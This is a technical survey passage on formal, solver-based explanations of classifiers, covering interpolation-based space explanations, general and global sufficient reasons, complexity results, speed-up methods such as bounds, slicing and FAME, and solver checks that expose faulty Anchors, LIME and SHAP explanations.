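Suppose that $A \wedge B$ has no solution. A Craig interpolant is a formula $I$ with three properties:

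- $A$ entails $I$.
- $I \wedge B$ has no solution.
- $I$ contains only variables that occur in both $A$ and $B$.

For a classifier, let $A$ be the instance and $B$ the rest of the sufficiency test, $D \wedge M \wedge \neg c$. The first property then makes $I$ true of the instance, and the second makes $I$ a correct rule. The third keeps the hidden units out of the rule, because they occur only in $B$.

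The solver can read an interpolant off its own proof. For linear inequalities, the method relies on Farkas' lemma: if a set of inequalities has no solution, then some of them, multiplied by non-negative constants and added up, give an impossible statement such as $0 \ge 3$. For the applicant $(8, 3, 9)$, one such proof takes two inequalities from the instance and three from the rest:

$$\begin{aligned}
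\text{from } A: &\quad x_1 \ge 8, \quad -x_2 \ge -3 & \Rightarrow\quad x_1 - x_2 \ge 5\\
\text{from } B: &\quad h_1 \ge x_1 - x_2, \quad h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_1 + h_2 < 2 & \Rightarrow\quad x_1 - x_2 < 2
\end{aligned}$$

The two sums contradict each other, and either can give the rule. The "strong" algorithm returns the sum from $A$, which is $x_1 - x_2 \ge 5$ and covers 12.5% of the space. Its dual, the "weak" algorithm, returns the negation of the sum from $B$, which is $x_1 - x_2 \ge 2$ and covers the whole triangle. A "mid" setting puts the constant between 2 and 5. "Strong" and "weak" are meant in the logical sense, so more inputs meet a weaker condition.

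Interpolation needs no feature order, but the result depends on which proof the solver happens to find. The loan applicant has at least three:

| Lower bounds in the proof | Strong | Weak | Coverage, weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 \ge x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 \ge 0$ | $x_1 - x_2 \ge 5$ | $x_1 - x_2 \ge 2$ | 32% |
| $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge x_3 - 6$ | $x_3 \ge 9$ | $x_3 \ge 8$ | 20% |
| $h_1 \ge x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 \ge x_3 - 6$ | $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \ge 14$ | $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \ge 8$ | 28.4% |

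In a larger network, the proof has to cover many combinations of on and off units, and each combination can contribute its own inequality. Space explanations are long in practice because a second algorithm then joins these inequalities, typically with "and", or with "or" in its dual version.

*Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) credits the idea of treating an interpolant as an explanation to the philosophers Hintikka and Halonen, and adapts it to statistical inference. Its interpolants typically describe the activations of a hidden layer, and they lack the strict guarantee of a logical proof.

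### What space explanations gain, and what they cost

Labbaf and colleagues built a tool, SpEXplAIn, on top of the SMT solver OpenSMT2. It offers three operations, which users can combine:

- *Generalize* computes an interpolant from an instance or from any rule that is already correct, such as an interval rule.
- *Reduce* removes inequalities that the proof does not need, which makes the rule both shorter and wider.
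- *Capture* keeps most features at the instance's values and generalises only a few chosen ones, to show how those few interact.

Their main test was the network for heart attack risk from the section on widening, which has one hidden layer of 50 units. These are the averages over 303 patients, with the weak algorithm for both interpolation rows:

| Method | Features no longer fixed to one value | Equations and inequalities | Time (s) |
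|---|---|---|---|
| Interval rule | 79% | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| Interpolation from the patient's values | 100% | 51.0 | 0.04 |
| Interpolation from the interval rule | 100% | 63.5 | 2.53 |

Interpolation from the patient's values was about 13 times as fast as widening because it needs one solver call instead of 40. The resulting rule also let every feature vary from the patient's exact value. However, one interpolation algorithm, which splits the strong condition into several separate ones, returned the exact values without generalising them.

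The first column counts a feature as relaxed however little it can move, so it does not measure coverage. Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, estimated coverage for the same task by drawing random inputs and counting how many met each condition. The weak explanations covered 0.35% of the input space on average, the mid ones 0.034% and the strong ones 0.00077%, so the choice of algorithm changed average coverage by a factor of about 450.

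Labbaf and colleagues report no such figures for interval rules, so the evidence that space explanations cover more is indirect. When they compared the two kinds of rule for the same patient, neither contained the other. But a rule that fixes even one continuous feature to a single value covers 0% of the space, and the interval rules fixed between two and three features on average. The interpolants therefore probably cover more of the space for most patients, although the limit on widening attempts may have kept the interval rules narrower than they could have been. An interpolant is certain to cover at least as much only when interpolation starts from the interval rule, because it then contains that rule by construction. In the experiments, interpolants produced this way were strictly larger.

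#### Length and readability

A linked condition such as "income exceeds debt by at least 2" can be easier to read than a box, because it is shorter than a pair of ranges and closer to how the loan model works. But 51 inequalities over 13 medical measurements are hard to read, and Leopardi and colleagues describe the formulas as unreadable. The length also varies with the algorithm. On a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 200 hidden units, the weak explanations had 209 inequalities, while an even weaker kind averaged 67,331.

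Removing unnecessary inequalities can shorten the explanations, but it does not always finish. On the heart attack network, removing all of them cut the strong explanations from 51 inequalities to 3.8, fewer than in the interval rules. But each remaining inequality can still involve all 13 features, and the average time rose from 0.04 to 16.8 seconds. For an obesity classifier with three hidden layers, this full reduction did not finish 50 instances within two hours. A quicker reduction finished, but shortened the weak explanations only from 46 to 42 inequalities. On the digits, neither reduction finished for the strong, mid or weak explanations.

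The running time of interpolation depends more on the depth of the network than on the size of the input. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged the digit images from $10 \times 10$ to $50 \times 50$ pixels, interpolation's running time stayed fairly stable, while VeriX's rose steeply because VeriX tests one pixel at a time. Adding hidden layers slowed interpolation more than it slowed VeriX.

Capture makes the result easier to read but less general. For two features, such as age and blood pressure, it produces a region that fits on a graph. After full reduction, this region was larger than the matching slice of an ordinary space explanation in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the features. In most of the remaining cases, neither contained the other. The other 11 features keep the patient's exact values, so the condition covers 0% of the full space. One of these graphs shows high risk for older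 patients with *lower* blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues present it as resembling a real-world pattern, but high blood pressure is the usual risk factor, so the graph may instead show an odd pattern the network has learned.

Leopardi and colleagues try to summarise a long formula geometrically. They search for the longest straight line inside the region and report its equation. With both features scaled to run from 0 to 1, one such line is

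$$0.3 \le \text{age} \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{cholesterol} = -0.096 \cdot \text{age} + 0.24.$$

The longest line within a region is much easier to read than the original formula, and it is still a correct rule because the regions are convex and so contain every line between two of their points. But a line has no area, so it loses the coverage that was the reason for moving beyond intervals, and it is best read as a description of the region's shape. Four of the illustrated regions were close to spherical, so the direction of the longest line meant little even as a description.

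### Features with many values

A rule can also go beyond intervals by keeping one condition per feature but allowing any set of values. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, develop this idea for features with finitely many values. In their example, a classifier labels Susan, who is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight, as susceptible to a disease. Her age and blood type are sufficient for this result, which gives the reason "age at least 55 and blood type A". But the classifier would give the same result for blood type B, so the more informative reason is "age at least 55 and blood type A or B".

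They call this a general sufficient reason. It is a conjunction of conditions, at most one per feature, that meets three requirements:

1. It is true of the instance and guarantees the prediction.
2. Nobody can weaken it, by adding a value or dropping a condition, without losing the guarantee.
3. No other condition that meets the first two requirements uses only some of its features.

General reasons can distinguish classifiers that ordinary reasons cannot. Ji and Darwiche describe a second classifier for which Susan has the same sufficient feature sets, {age, blood type} and {age, weight}. Its general reasons differ because it accepts blood types A and O instead of A and B, and accepts normal weight as well as overweight.

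A general sufficient reason can leave out values that might change the prediction, so, unlike an interval rule, it can have the form "under 30 or over 40". For features with finitely many values, it amounts to an inflated explanation in the formal sense, without the restriction to a single interval.

The third requirement in Ji and Darwiche's definition excludes some wide rules. One is the 81% rule on income and employment from the section on widening, which includes employment as a cause even though income would have been enough for the applicant. Excluding such rules is reasonable for explaining one decision, but less so for learning how the model treats applicants in general.

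They treat contrastive sets in the same way. For Susan, the contrastive set {weight, blood type} allows six combinations of new values, and only some of them change the prediction. Violating a "general necessary reason" guarantees the change. One of Susan's is "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB", so any patient who is otherwise like her but has blood type O and is not overweight gets the opposite prediction.

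Ji and Darwiche compute these reasons from decision graphs, which are decision trees whose branches may merge. They first collect the inputs that get the class and would keep it if any of their values changed to Susan's. One pass over the graph gives a formula for this set. The general sufficient reasons are the weakest conditions that entail the formula, after removing those that fail the third requirement. The method also works for random forests and some neural networks, but only after they are compiled into a decision graph.

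### Rules without an instance

All the rules so far start from one input. A global sufficient reason for class $c$ is a condition $\varphi$, defined without starting from a particular input, such that every input that satisfies $\varphi$ gets class $c$. *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026) studies such conditions for classifiers with yes/no features and two classes. The conditions are conjunctions of comparisons between a feature and a value or between two features. One example for a bank is "the applicant has stable employment, and has existing debt exactly when they have a good credit history".

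Without an instance that it must cover, a condition can be vacuous. For example, no input satisfies "$v_1 = 1$ and $v_1 = 0$", so this condition is a global sufficient reason for every class. Calautti and colleagues therefore look for maximal conditions, in two senses. A sufficient condition is maximal by inclusion if no other covers all the same inputs and more, and maximal by number if no other covers more inputs.

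The difficulty of checking a given condition has been classified for three kinds of model: perceptrons, which are linear classifiers; multilayer perceptrons, which are ReLU networks; and binary decision diagrams, which are decision graphs whose yes/no tests check each feature at most once on any path.

| Question | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron | Binary decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the condition sufficient? | in L | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
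| Is it maximal by number? | in L | in $\Pi_2^P$; NP-hard and co-NP-hard | in $\Pi_2^P$ |
| Is it maximal by inclusion? | in co-NP | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | $\Pi_2^P$-complete |

Problems in L need very little memory and take at most polynomial time. For a problem in co-NP, a short certificate can prove the answer "no"; here the certificate is a counterexample. The class $\Pi_2^P$ is one level above co-NP. To show that a condition is *not* maximal, one must find a larger condition and prove that it is sufficient, so each step of the search includes a complete sufficiency test. Entries marked only "in" are upper bounds, and the exact difficulty of those problems is open.

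Perceptrons are easy because each free feature has a known worst value. The linear model from the section on probability thresholds has weights $(5, 1, -3, 2, -1)$ and threshold 5. Its lowest possible sum is $-4$, 9 short of a "yes". Fixing a feature at its better value raises this minimum by the absolute value of its weight, so it is best to fix the features with the largest absolute weights first. Setting the first feature to 1, the third to 0 and the fourth to 1 adds $5 + 3 + 2 = 10$, which is more than the 9 needed. These three conditions leave two features free, so they cover 4 of the 32 inputs, and no sufficient condition covers more.

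That includes conditions that link features. Calautti and colleagues prove that every global sufficient reason for a perceptron has a counterpart that covers the same number of inputs without linking features. This result does not extend to real-valued features, since the linked condition in the loan example covers twice as much as the best box.

The result for decision diagrams surprised Calautti and colleagues, because people usually consider these diagrams easier to interpret than neural networks. The difficulty comes from conditions that link features. If a condition only fixes features at values, one can check it by following the remaining paths to see whether any leads to the other class. But a condition such as $v_3 = v_4$ links tests in different parts of the diagram. The hardness proof takes a propositional formula and gives each occurrence of a variable its own name, which makes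 the formula easy to turn into a diagram. The condition then requires all copies of a variable to be equal, which makes the problem as hard as it is for the original formula.

A global necessary reason is a condition that every input of the class satisfies. In earlier work, Calautti and colleagues showed that checking one for a decision diagram takes only polynomial time, which makes it much easier than checking a sufficient condition. The hardness results for sufficient conditions also hold for models with real-valued features, but the upper bounds do not automatically carry over. Calautti and colleagues leave the real-valued case open, along with practical algorithms based on SAT or SMT solvers.

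### Rules for a whole model

A single rule rarely covers a whole class, so a description of the complete model needs a set of rules. For the loan model, an obvious candidate is

$$x_1 - x_2 \ge 2 \quad\text{or}\quad x_3 \ge 8.$$

Both parts are correct rules for approval, and together they cover 45.6% of the input space, while the model approves 47.3%. The missing 1.7% are applicants such as $(6, 5, 7)$, whose income exceeds their debt by only 1 and who have worked for only seven years. Neither hidden unit reaches 2 alone, but $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$ add up to 2, so the model approves.

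A solver can find such gaps with the sufficiency test turned around. Instead of looking for an input that meets a rule and is rejected, it looks for an approved input that meets none of the rules:

$$D \wedge M \wedge c \wedge \neg R_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg R_k.$$

If this formula has no solution and each rule has passed the ordinary test, the set describes the class exactly. Here the solver could return $(6, 5, 7)$, and the proof that uses both units gives the missing rule, $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \ge 8$. The set is then complete, and its three rules are the weak interpolants in the table for the applicant $(8, 3, 9)$.

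Boxes can always describe a tree ensemble exactly, since its thresholds divide the space into finitely many cells, but the size of this description is a problem. In *Minimal Rules from Decision Forests*, Pagliarini, Paradiso and colleagues (2024) start with a direct construction for a forest with majority voting. They choose a majority of the trees, choose a path to class $L$ in each, and join all the conditions on those paths with "and". Joining the conjunctions from every possible choice with "or" gives a formula that is true exactly when the forest predicts $L$. This formula is very long and redundant, so they look for the shortest equivalent.

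However, they require the short version to agree with the forest only on the training data, which is much weaker than a proof over the whole domain. In the loan ensemble from the section on forests, the model rejects everyone with an income below 5. If every training applicant with a debt below 4 has an income of at least 5, then "if debt is below 4, approve" counts as a valid rule, although a solver would refute it immediately. Their paper gives upper bounds on the difficulty of finding minimal rules, but no experiments. Finding a short one-way rule ("if the condition holds, the class is $L$") is in NP, while the bound for a rule that holds in both directions is nondeterministic exponential time.

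Other methods use logic to choose the rules but not to prove them. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* takes candidate rules from the trees and selects among them with answer set programming, in which a solver finds combinations that meet stated constraints and preferences. It evaluates the rules by how well they fit data. OptExplain combines logical reasoning with sampling and optimisation, and it measures the fidelity of its final rule sets, which is the share of sampled inputs on which the rules and the model agree.

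High fidelity is evidence that a rule set summarizes a model well, but it does not show in which direction the rules err. If the two-part rule set for the loan model rejects everyone it does not cover, its fidelity under a uniform distribution is 98.3%, and all its errors are rejections of applicants whom the model would approve. Another rule set with the same fidelity could have only the opposite errors, approving applicants whom the model would reject. Running the sufficiency test on each extracted rule would distinguish the two cases, whatever method produced the rules.

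## Running time and the size of model that can be handled

The time needed to explain a prediction depends on how many queries the solver runs and how long each one takes. The number of queries is fairly predictable, because the deletion algorithm makes one per feature and widening adds more for each feature that remains. The time per query depends on the model, and for a neural network it can grow exponentially with the number of units.

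Gomes and colleagues timed plain deletion on images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so plain deletion always takes 784 queries, and only the time per query varies. On a network with four layers of eight units, it took 73 seconds per image, or 0.09 seconds per query. On a network with six such layers, it took 459 seconds, or 0.58 seconds per query. The 16 extra units made each query take about six times as long.

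### Difficulty by type of model

Linear classifiers are the easiest because the worst value of each free feature doesn't depend on the other features. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) use this to find a smallest sufficient set in little more time than it takes to sort the features.

One example is a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies one probability per feature. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the classifier is linear. It predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from which of four stations the listener likes. For a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, it predicts "young" with a lead of 2.56. Changing the answer for each station could reduce this lead by 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49 respectively. The algorithm fixes the features with the largest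 possible reductions first, and stops when the remaining reductions add up to less than the lead. Here it stops after fixing stations 1 and 2, because the other two can reduce the lead by at most 2.49 in total.

Single decision trees are also easy, because a tree has only as many paths as leaves. An algorithm can test a premise by checking whether any path to another class is compatible with the fixed values. This takes polynomial time and needs no solver. Finding a smallest set is harder, since the number of candidate sets grows exponentially. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that this problem is NP-complete even for a single tree.

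*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves that the sufficiency test itself is co-NP-complete for random forests, because a majority vote can represent a propositional formula. For a formula that joins $n$ conjunctions with "or", the forest has one tree per conjunction, which votes 1 when that conjunction is true, and $n - 1$ trees that always vote 1. The forest then predicts 1 exactly when at least one conjunction is true. The empty premise is therefore sufficient for class 1 exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding that is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

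ReLU networks can also compute Boolean formulas. For inputs of 0 and 1, $\max(0, x + y - 1)$ computes "$x$ and $y$", and $1 - x$ computes "not $x$". The sufficiency test is therefore co-NP-complete for these networks too.

| Model | Test one premise | Find one minimal set | Is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Single tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
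| Random forest | co-NP-complete | one such test per feature | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| ReLU network | co-NP-complete | one such test per feature | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

The class $\Sigma_2^P$ is one level above NP, so even after guessing the right set, one must solve a co-NP problem to confirm it. Checking a given set is also hard for forests. Izza and Marques-Silva show that deciding whether the set is both sufficient and minimal is $D^P$-complete, meaning that it combines a co-NP question, whether the set is sufficient, with an NP question, whether there is a counterexample for each feature one might drop.

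Forests are easier to explain than networks in practice, although the two are equally hard in theory. Forests of 100 trees often take less than a second to explain, as reported in the section on widening, while Marques-Silva wrote in his 2024 survey that medium and large neural networks had been a challenge since the first attempts. He credits the results for forests to propositional encodings, which can be solved with highly optimised SAT solvers. Networks also need arithmetic over real numbers, and most of the recent work on speed is about them.

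### Answering queries with bounds

Before each solver query, Gomes and colleagues try rough bounds from interval arithmetic, which gives a range for every unit, layer by layer. For the loan applicant $(8, 3, 9)$ with income free, $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[-3, 7]$, so $h_1$ lies in $[0, 7]$. Employment is still fixed at nine years, so $h_2 = 3$. The score therefore lies in $[1, 8]$, which means every such applicant is approved and income can stay free without a solver query. If all three features are free, the bounds on the score are $[-2, 12]$, which do not settle the decision, so a solver query is needed.

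Even then, the ranges can replace the wider ranges in the big-M encoding and show that some units are always on or always off. A unit that is always on outputs its weighted sum, and one that is always off outputs 0, so neither needs a 0/1 variable. In the loan model, the second unit is always on while employment is fixed at nine years. In the networks that Gomes and colleagues tested, using these ranges removed between 32% and 68% of the 0/1 variables from the queries sent to the solver. Ranges computed once for the whole domain had removed at most 23%.

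Bounds can prove that a feature is unnecessary, but never that it is needed. Suppose a model has an input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x),$$

and approves when $h_1 + h_2 \le 1.5$. The sum equals $|x|$, which never exceeds 1, so the model always approves and $x$ is unnecessary. Interval arithmetic gives each unit the range $[0, 1]$ and the sum the range $[0, 2]$. It has lost the information that both units depend on the same input, and it allows both to be 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be $1$ and $-1$. A method that relied on these bounds alone would keep $x$. Its explanation would still be sufficient, but not minimal. Gomes and colleagues avoid this by giving every unsettled query to a MILP solver, so they get the same sets as plain deletion.

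They compared the two methods on 14 networks. These are some of the total times:

| Dataset (features) | Layers × units | Instances | Solver only (s) | Bounds first (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13) | 6 × 8 | 18 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Sonar (60) | 6 × 8 | 21 | 16.5 | 31.8 |
| Sonar (60) | 8 × 12 | 21 | 160.8 | 58.5 |
| Digits (64) | 6 × 12 | 180 | 3,505 | 376 |
| MNIST (784) | 4 × 8 | 20 | 1,456 | 2,444 |
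| MNIST (784) | 6 × 8 | 20 | 9,171 | 2,513 |

The headline 89% reduction in running time is for the largest Digits network. The new method was slower on eight of the 14 networks, mostly the small ones, where computing bounds takes more time than it saves. It was faster on the networks that had previously taken longest, where saving time is most useful.

The reported times for the solver alone probably leave out part of its work, so the total times are safer evidence. For the largest MNIST network, the solver's time reportedly fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 seconds, or less than 7 milliseconds per image. That seems too short, because the solver has to find a counterexample for every pixel that stays in the explanation. The reported solver time on the other four datasets is also hard to believe, at about 3 milliseconds per instance regardless of the size of the network.

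### Slicing the domain

In the example with $|x|$, the bounds become exact if we split the domain at zero. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $h_2$ is always 0 and the sum lies in $[0, 1]$. The other half is symmetric. Interval arithmetic can now prove both halves, which together cover the whole domain.

In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) apply this idea to explanations. They cut the domain of a feature at its midpoint and run a separate query on each part. A premise is sufficient for the whole domain exactly when it is sufficient for every part, so slicing does not change the answer. If one part contains a counterexample, the solver can skip the rest. Within each part, the ranges of the units are narrower and more units are always on or always off. But each additional sliced feature doubles the number of parts, so Queiroz and colleagues slice at most three randomly chosen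 features, which gives up to eight parts.

They tested networks with two, three and four hidden layers of 16 units each. The baseline was plain deletion with a MILP solver, and the times are totals over a fixed set of instances:

| Dataset (features) | 2 layers, unsliced (s) | 4 layers, unsliced (s) | 4 layers, 3 features sliced (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto (25) | 12.6 | 387 | 460 |
| Hepatitis (19) | 4.5 | 463 | 626 |
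| Australian (14) | 32.2 | 6,156 | 3,867 |
| Heart-Statlog (13) | 9.7 | 3,318 | 1,974 |
| Glass (9) | 5.8 | 218 | 171 |

Slicing cut running time by up to 40% on four-layer networks, but increased it on two of the five. It never reduced the time on two-layer networks. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. For the three-layer Auto network, slicing one feature cut the time by 13%, slicing two raised it by 22% and slicing three cut it by 9%, although none of these removed any 0/1 variables.

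Without slicing, going from two to four hidden layers made explanations take 30 to 340 times as long. A 40% saving makes up for only a small part of that, and adding even one more layer without increasing the running time would require a much larger saving. Queiroz and colleagues suggest choosing the features to slice more carefully, which seems worthwhile, since their random choices removed 23% of the 0/1 variables on Australian and none on Auto.

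### Freeing many features at once

Both methods described so far use an exact solver to make the final decision. FAME, whose linear bounds and knapsack step were described in the section on minimal sets, drops most features without using an exact solver. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that its bounds can be computed on GPUs, while exact solvers for networks, such as Marabou, run only on CPUs.

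Linear bounds are tighter than plain intervals because they include how each unit depends on the inputs, but they can still be too loose on a deep network. If every pixel may change at once, the bounds may fail to confirm the prediction even for the original image, and then FAME cannot free anything. It therefore computes bounds for inputs in which at most $m$ pixels differ from the original. If a group of up to $m$ pixels passes the test, FAME can free them all together, because the bounds already cover every input that changes only those pixels. It then recalculates the bounds with this group free and up to $m$ other pixels allowed to change.

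The knapsack problem is NP-hard with more than two classes, so FAME uses a greedy rule. Suppose the predicted class's lead may fall by at most 10 against one rival and 20 against another, and freeing one of three features would use up the following amounts:

| Feature | First rival (limit 10) | Second rival (limit 20) | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

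FAME frees feature C first because C's largest share is smaller than any other feature's largest share. In a single round, this rule was 9 to 12 times as fast as solving the MILP exactly, and it freed at most about nine fewer features on average.

The main experiments compared FAME with VeriX+ on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The explanations hold only for small changes, up to 0.05 per pixel for digits and 0.01 for signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average number of features kept and the time per image:

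| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dense | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, dense | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME's sets can be smaller than those of VeriX+ because the two methods free features in different orders. The paper's largest speed-up, 25 times, is on the convolutional network for signs and compares FAME without a proof of minimality to VeriX+ with one. When FAME also proves minimality, the reduction in running time falls to 25%. On that network, the exact step took about 131 seconds and left the average size unchanged, so all of this time went into confirming that the remaining features were needed. Someone who only needs a sufficient premise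 could skip the exact step.

Another way to avoid hard queries is to shrink the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) does this with abstraction and refinement, a technique from software and hardware verification. The solver works on a reduced network built so that any proof of sufficiency also holds for the original. If the reduced network is too coarse to decide a query, the method restores some of the detail and tries again. Unlike using bounds alone, this process still guarantees a minimal set. In the paper's comparison with Anchors and SIS, two faster tools that give no guarantees, at most 25% of those tools' explanations were sufficient.

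### The largest networks so far

How large a network a method can handle depends heavily on what it promises. These are the largest networks for which the 2026 experiments above report times:

| Guarantee | Network | Time per instance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, whole domain | 8 layers of 12 units, 60 features | 2.8 s |
| Minimal, whole domain | 6 layers of 8 units, 784 pixels | 126 s |
| Minimal, small changes only | Convolutional, traffic signs | 138 s |
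| Sufficient, small changes only | ResNet-2B, 1,024 pixels | 32 min |

The limit for exact explanations over the whole domain is around a hundred units. The interpolation method from the previous section handled 200 hidden units, but it needs only one query and does not look for a minimal set of features. The convolutional network for traffic signs is also small. It distinguishes only ten kinds of sign, and Boumazouza and colleagues list ReLU activations only for its dense layer of 20 units.

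If the size of the changes to the input is limited, robustness verifiers can answer the queries, so faster verifiers make it faster to find explanations. Marques-Silva notes that finding such an explanation is about as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor that depends on the number of features.

ResNet-2B is a residual network with five convolutional layers and more than 4,000 ReLU units. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. FAME, using a powerful graphics processor, finished on every image it processed, and Boumazouza and colleagues believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. A single round of bounds freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper reports only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds a final check of single pixels. That check should only be able to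 free more pixels, and the paper doesn't explain the drop.

The explanations keep more than half of the image and cover only changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Training had made the network robust to changes of this size, so a network of the same shape without that training would probably be harder to explain.

### Transformers and language models

None of these experiments involved explaining a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. In 2024, Marques-Silva mentioned only "initial applications" of logic-based explanations in natural language processing. One obstacle is that linear arithmetic cannot express attention layers. The other is size, since exact methods are already hard to run on networks with a hundred units.

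*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) studies circuits, which are small parts of a transformer that carry out one task, and explicitly does not try to verify arbitrary language models from end to end. A solver can check whether a circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program on every input in a declared domain, or whether each connection in the circuit is necessary. If a circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a symbolic description of it instead, and the proof covers only that description.

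Single pixels would make poor features for interval rules even with much faster solvers. A rule that gives brightness ranges for 500 pixels is unreadable, and a pixel has no fixed meaning, since it may show part of a wheel in one photograph and sky in the next. If the object moves slightly, the photograph can stop satisfying the rule, although a person would see the same object.

Tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, have more meaning than pixels but cause different problems. They have no natural order, so a rule would have to list the allowed tokens instead of giving a range. A free token can also take any value in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Suppose a model classifies "a very good film" as positive. If "very" is free, it can become "not", which may well change the prediction. The explanation then has to include "very", even though that word is hardly the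 reason for the prediction. In most sentences, nearly every word would have to stay for the same reason. Declaring a domain of permitted words would avoid this, but the rule would then hold only for sentences made from those words.

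## Checking a rule, and when the check can be wrong

Checking an existing interval rule usually takes a single solver query, while finding one can take hundreds. The sufficiency test needs only a premise and a class, so the rule can come from any source, such as a sampling tool, a loan officer's experience, or last year's version of the model.

One candidate rule for the loan model is "if income is at least 6 and debt is at most 5, approve." The model approves 98.4% of applicants drawn uniformly at random from those who meet this premise. A sample of 100 therefore has about a one-in-five chance of containing no rejected applicant, which would make the rule look perfect. The solver instead searches for an applicant who meets the premise and has a score below 0. It can return $(6, 5, 0)$, whose score of $-1$ disproves the rule.

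A rule that does not come with an instance needs one more query, to confirm that at least one input meets its premise.

### From sampling tools to testable premises

Anchors starts from an instance and an empty premise, and adds conditions one at a time. For each candidate premise, it draws random inputs that meet the conditions and runs the model on them. The rule's estimated precision is the share of these inputs that the model assigns to the instance's class. Anchors stops when the samples show with high confidence that the precision exceeds a target, typically 95%. Its output is already a premise, so the solver can test it directly.

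LIME and SHAP produce a number for each feature instead. LIME fits a linear model to the predictions for random inputs around the instance and uses the weights as scores. SHAP fixes the features one at a time and computes how much fixing each one changes the model's average output, averaged over all possible orders. To get a premise from either tool, we can take the $k$ features with the largest scores and fix them at the instance's values. The user has to choose $k$.

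A SHAP ranking can put the wrong feature first even when the scores are exact. Létoffé and colleagues give a model with two yes/no features. It outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$ and $-0.5$ when $x_2 = 0$. For the instance $(1, 1)$, fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output 1, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The average outputs are:

| Fixed features | Average output |
|---|---|
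| none | 0.75 |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

Fixing $x_1$ raises the average by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is 0. Fixing $x_2$ raises the average by 0.5 if it comes first and leaves it unchanged if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. With $k = 1$, the ranking therefore gives the premise $x_2 = 1$, which a solver would refute with the input $(0, 1)$. The two effects of $x_1$ cancel in the average, but sufficiency does not depend on averages. Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores that use sufficient feature sets instead of average outputs.

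### How often the rules fail

The first systematic test dates from 2019. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, trained boosted trees with XGBoost on five datasets, using 50 trees of depth 3 per class. They explained every distinct instance with Anchors and LIME, and checked each explanation with the SMT solver Z3. The table gives the share of explanations that were incorrect (the solver found a counterexample), redundant (sufficient but not minimal), or both sufficient and minimal:

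| Dataset (instances) | Anchors: incorrect | Anchors: redundant | Anchors: minimal | LIME: incorrect | LIME: redundant | LIME: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (5,579) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| lending (4,414) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| recidivism (3,696) | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| compas (778) | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
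| german (1,000) | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

The experiment gave LIME an advantage by supplying the size of a minimal set that the solver had already found. The study did not include SHAP. The checks were fast, averaging 0.05 to 1.33 seconds per explanation depending on the dataset.

The Anchors rules mostly failed because they were too short. On *german*, they had 2.2 conditions on average, while the proved minimal sets had 9.0. On *lending*, where Anchors did well, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4.

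Many of the counterexamples may be inputs that never occur, and far more Anchors explanations passed the check when Yu and colleagues added background constraints. But some rules also fail on real data. In an example from the 2019 paper, a small model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the Anchors explanation has four conditions, on hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model does not use two of these features, hair and teeth.

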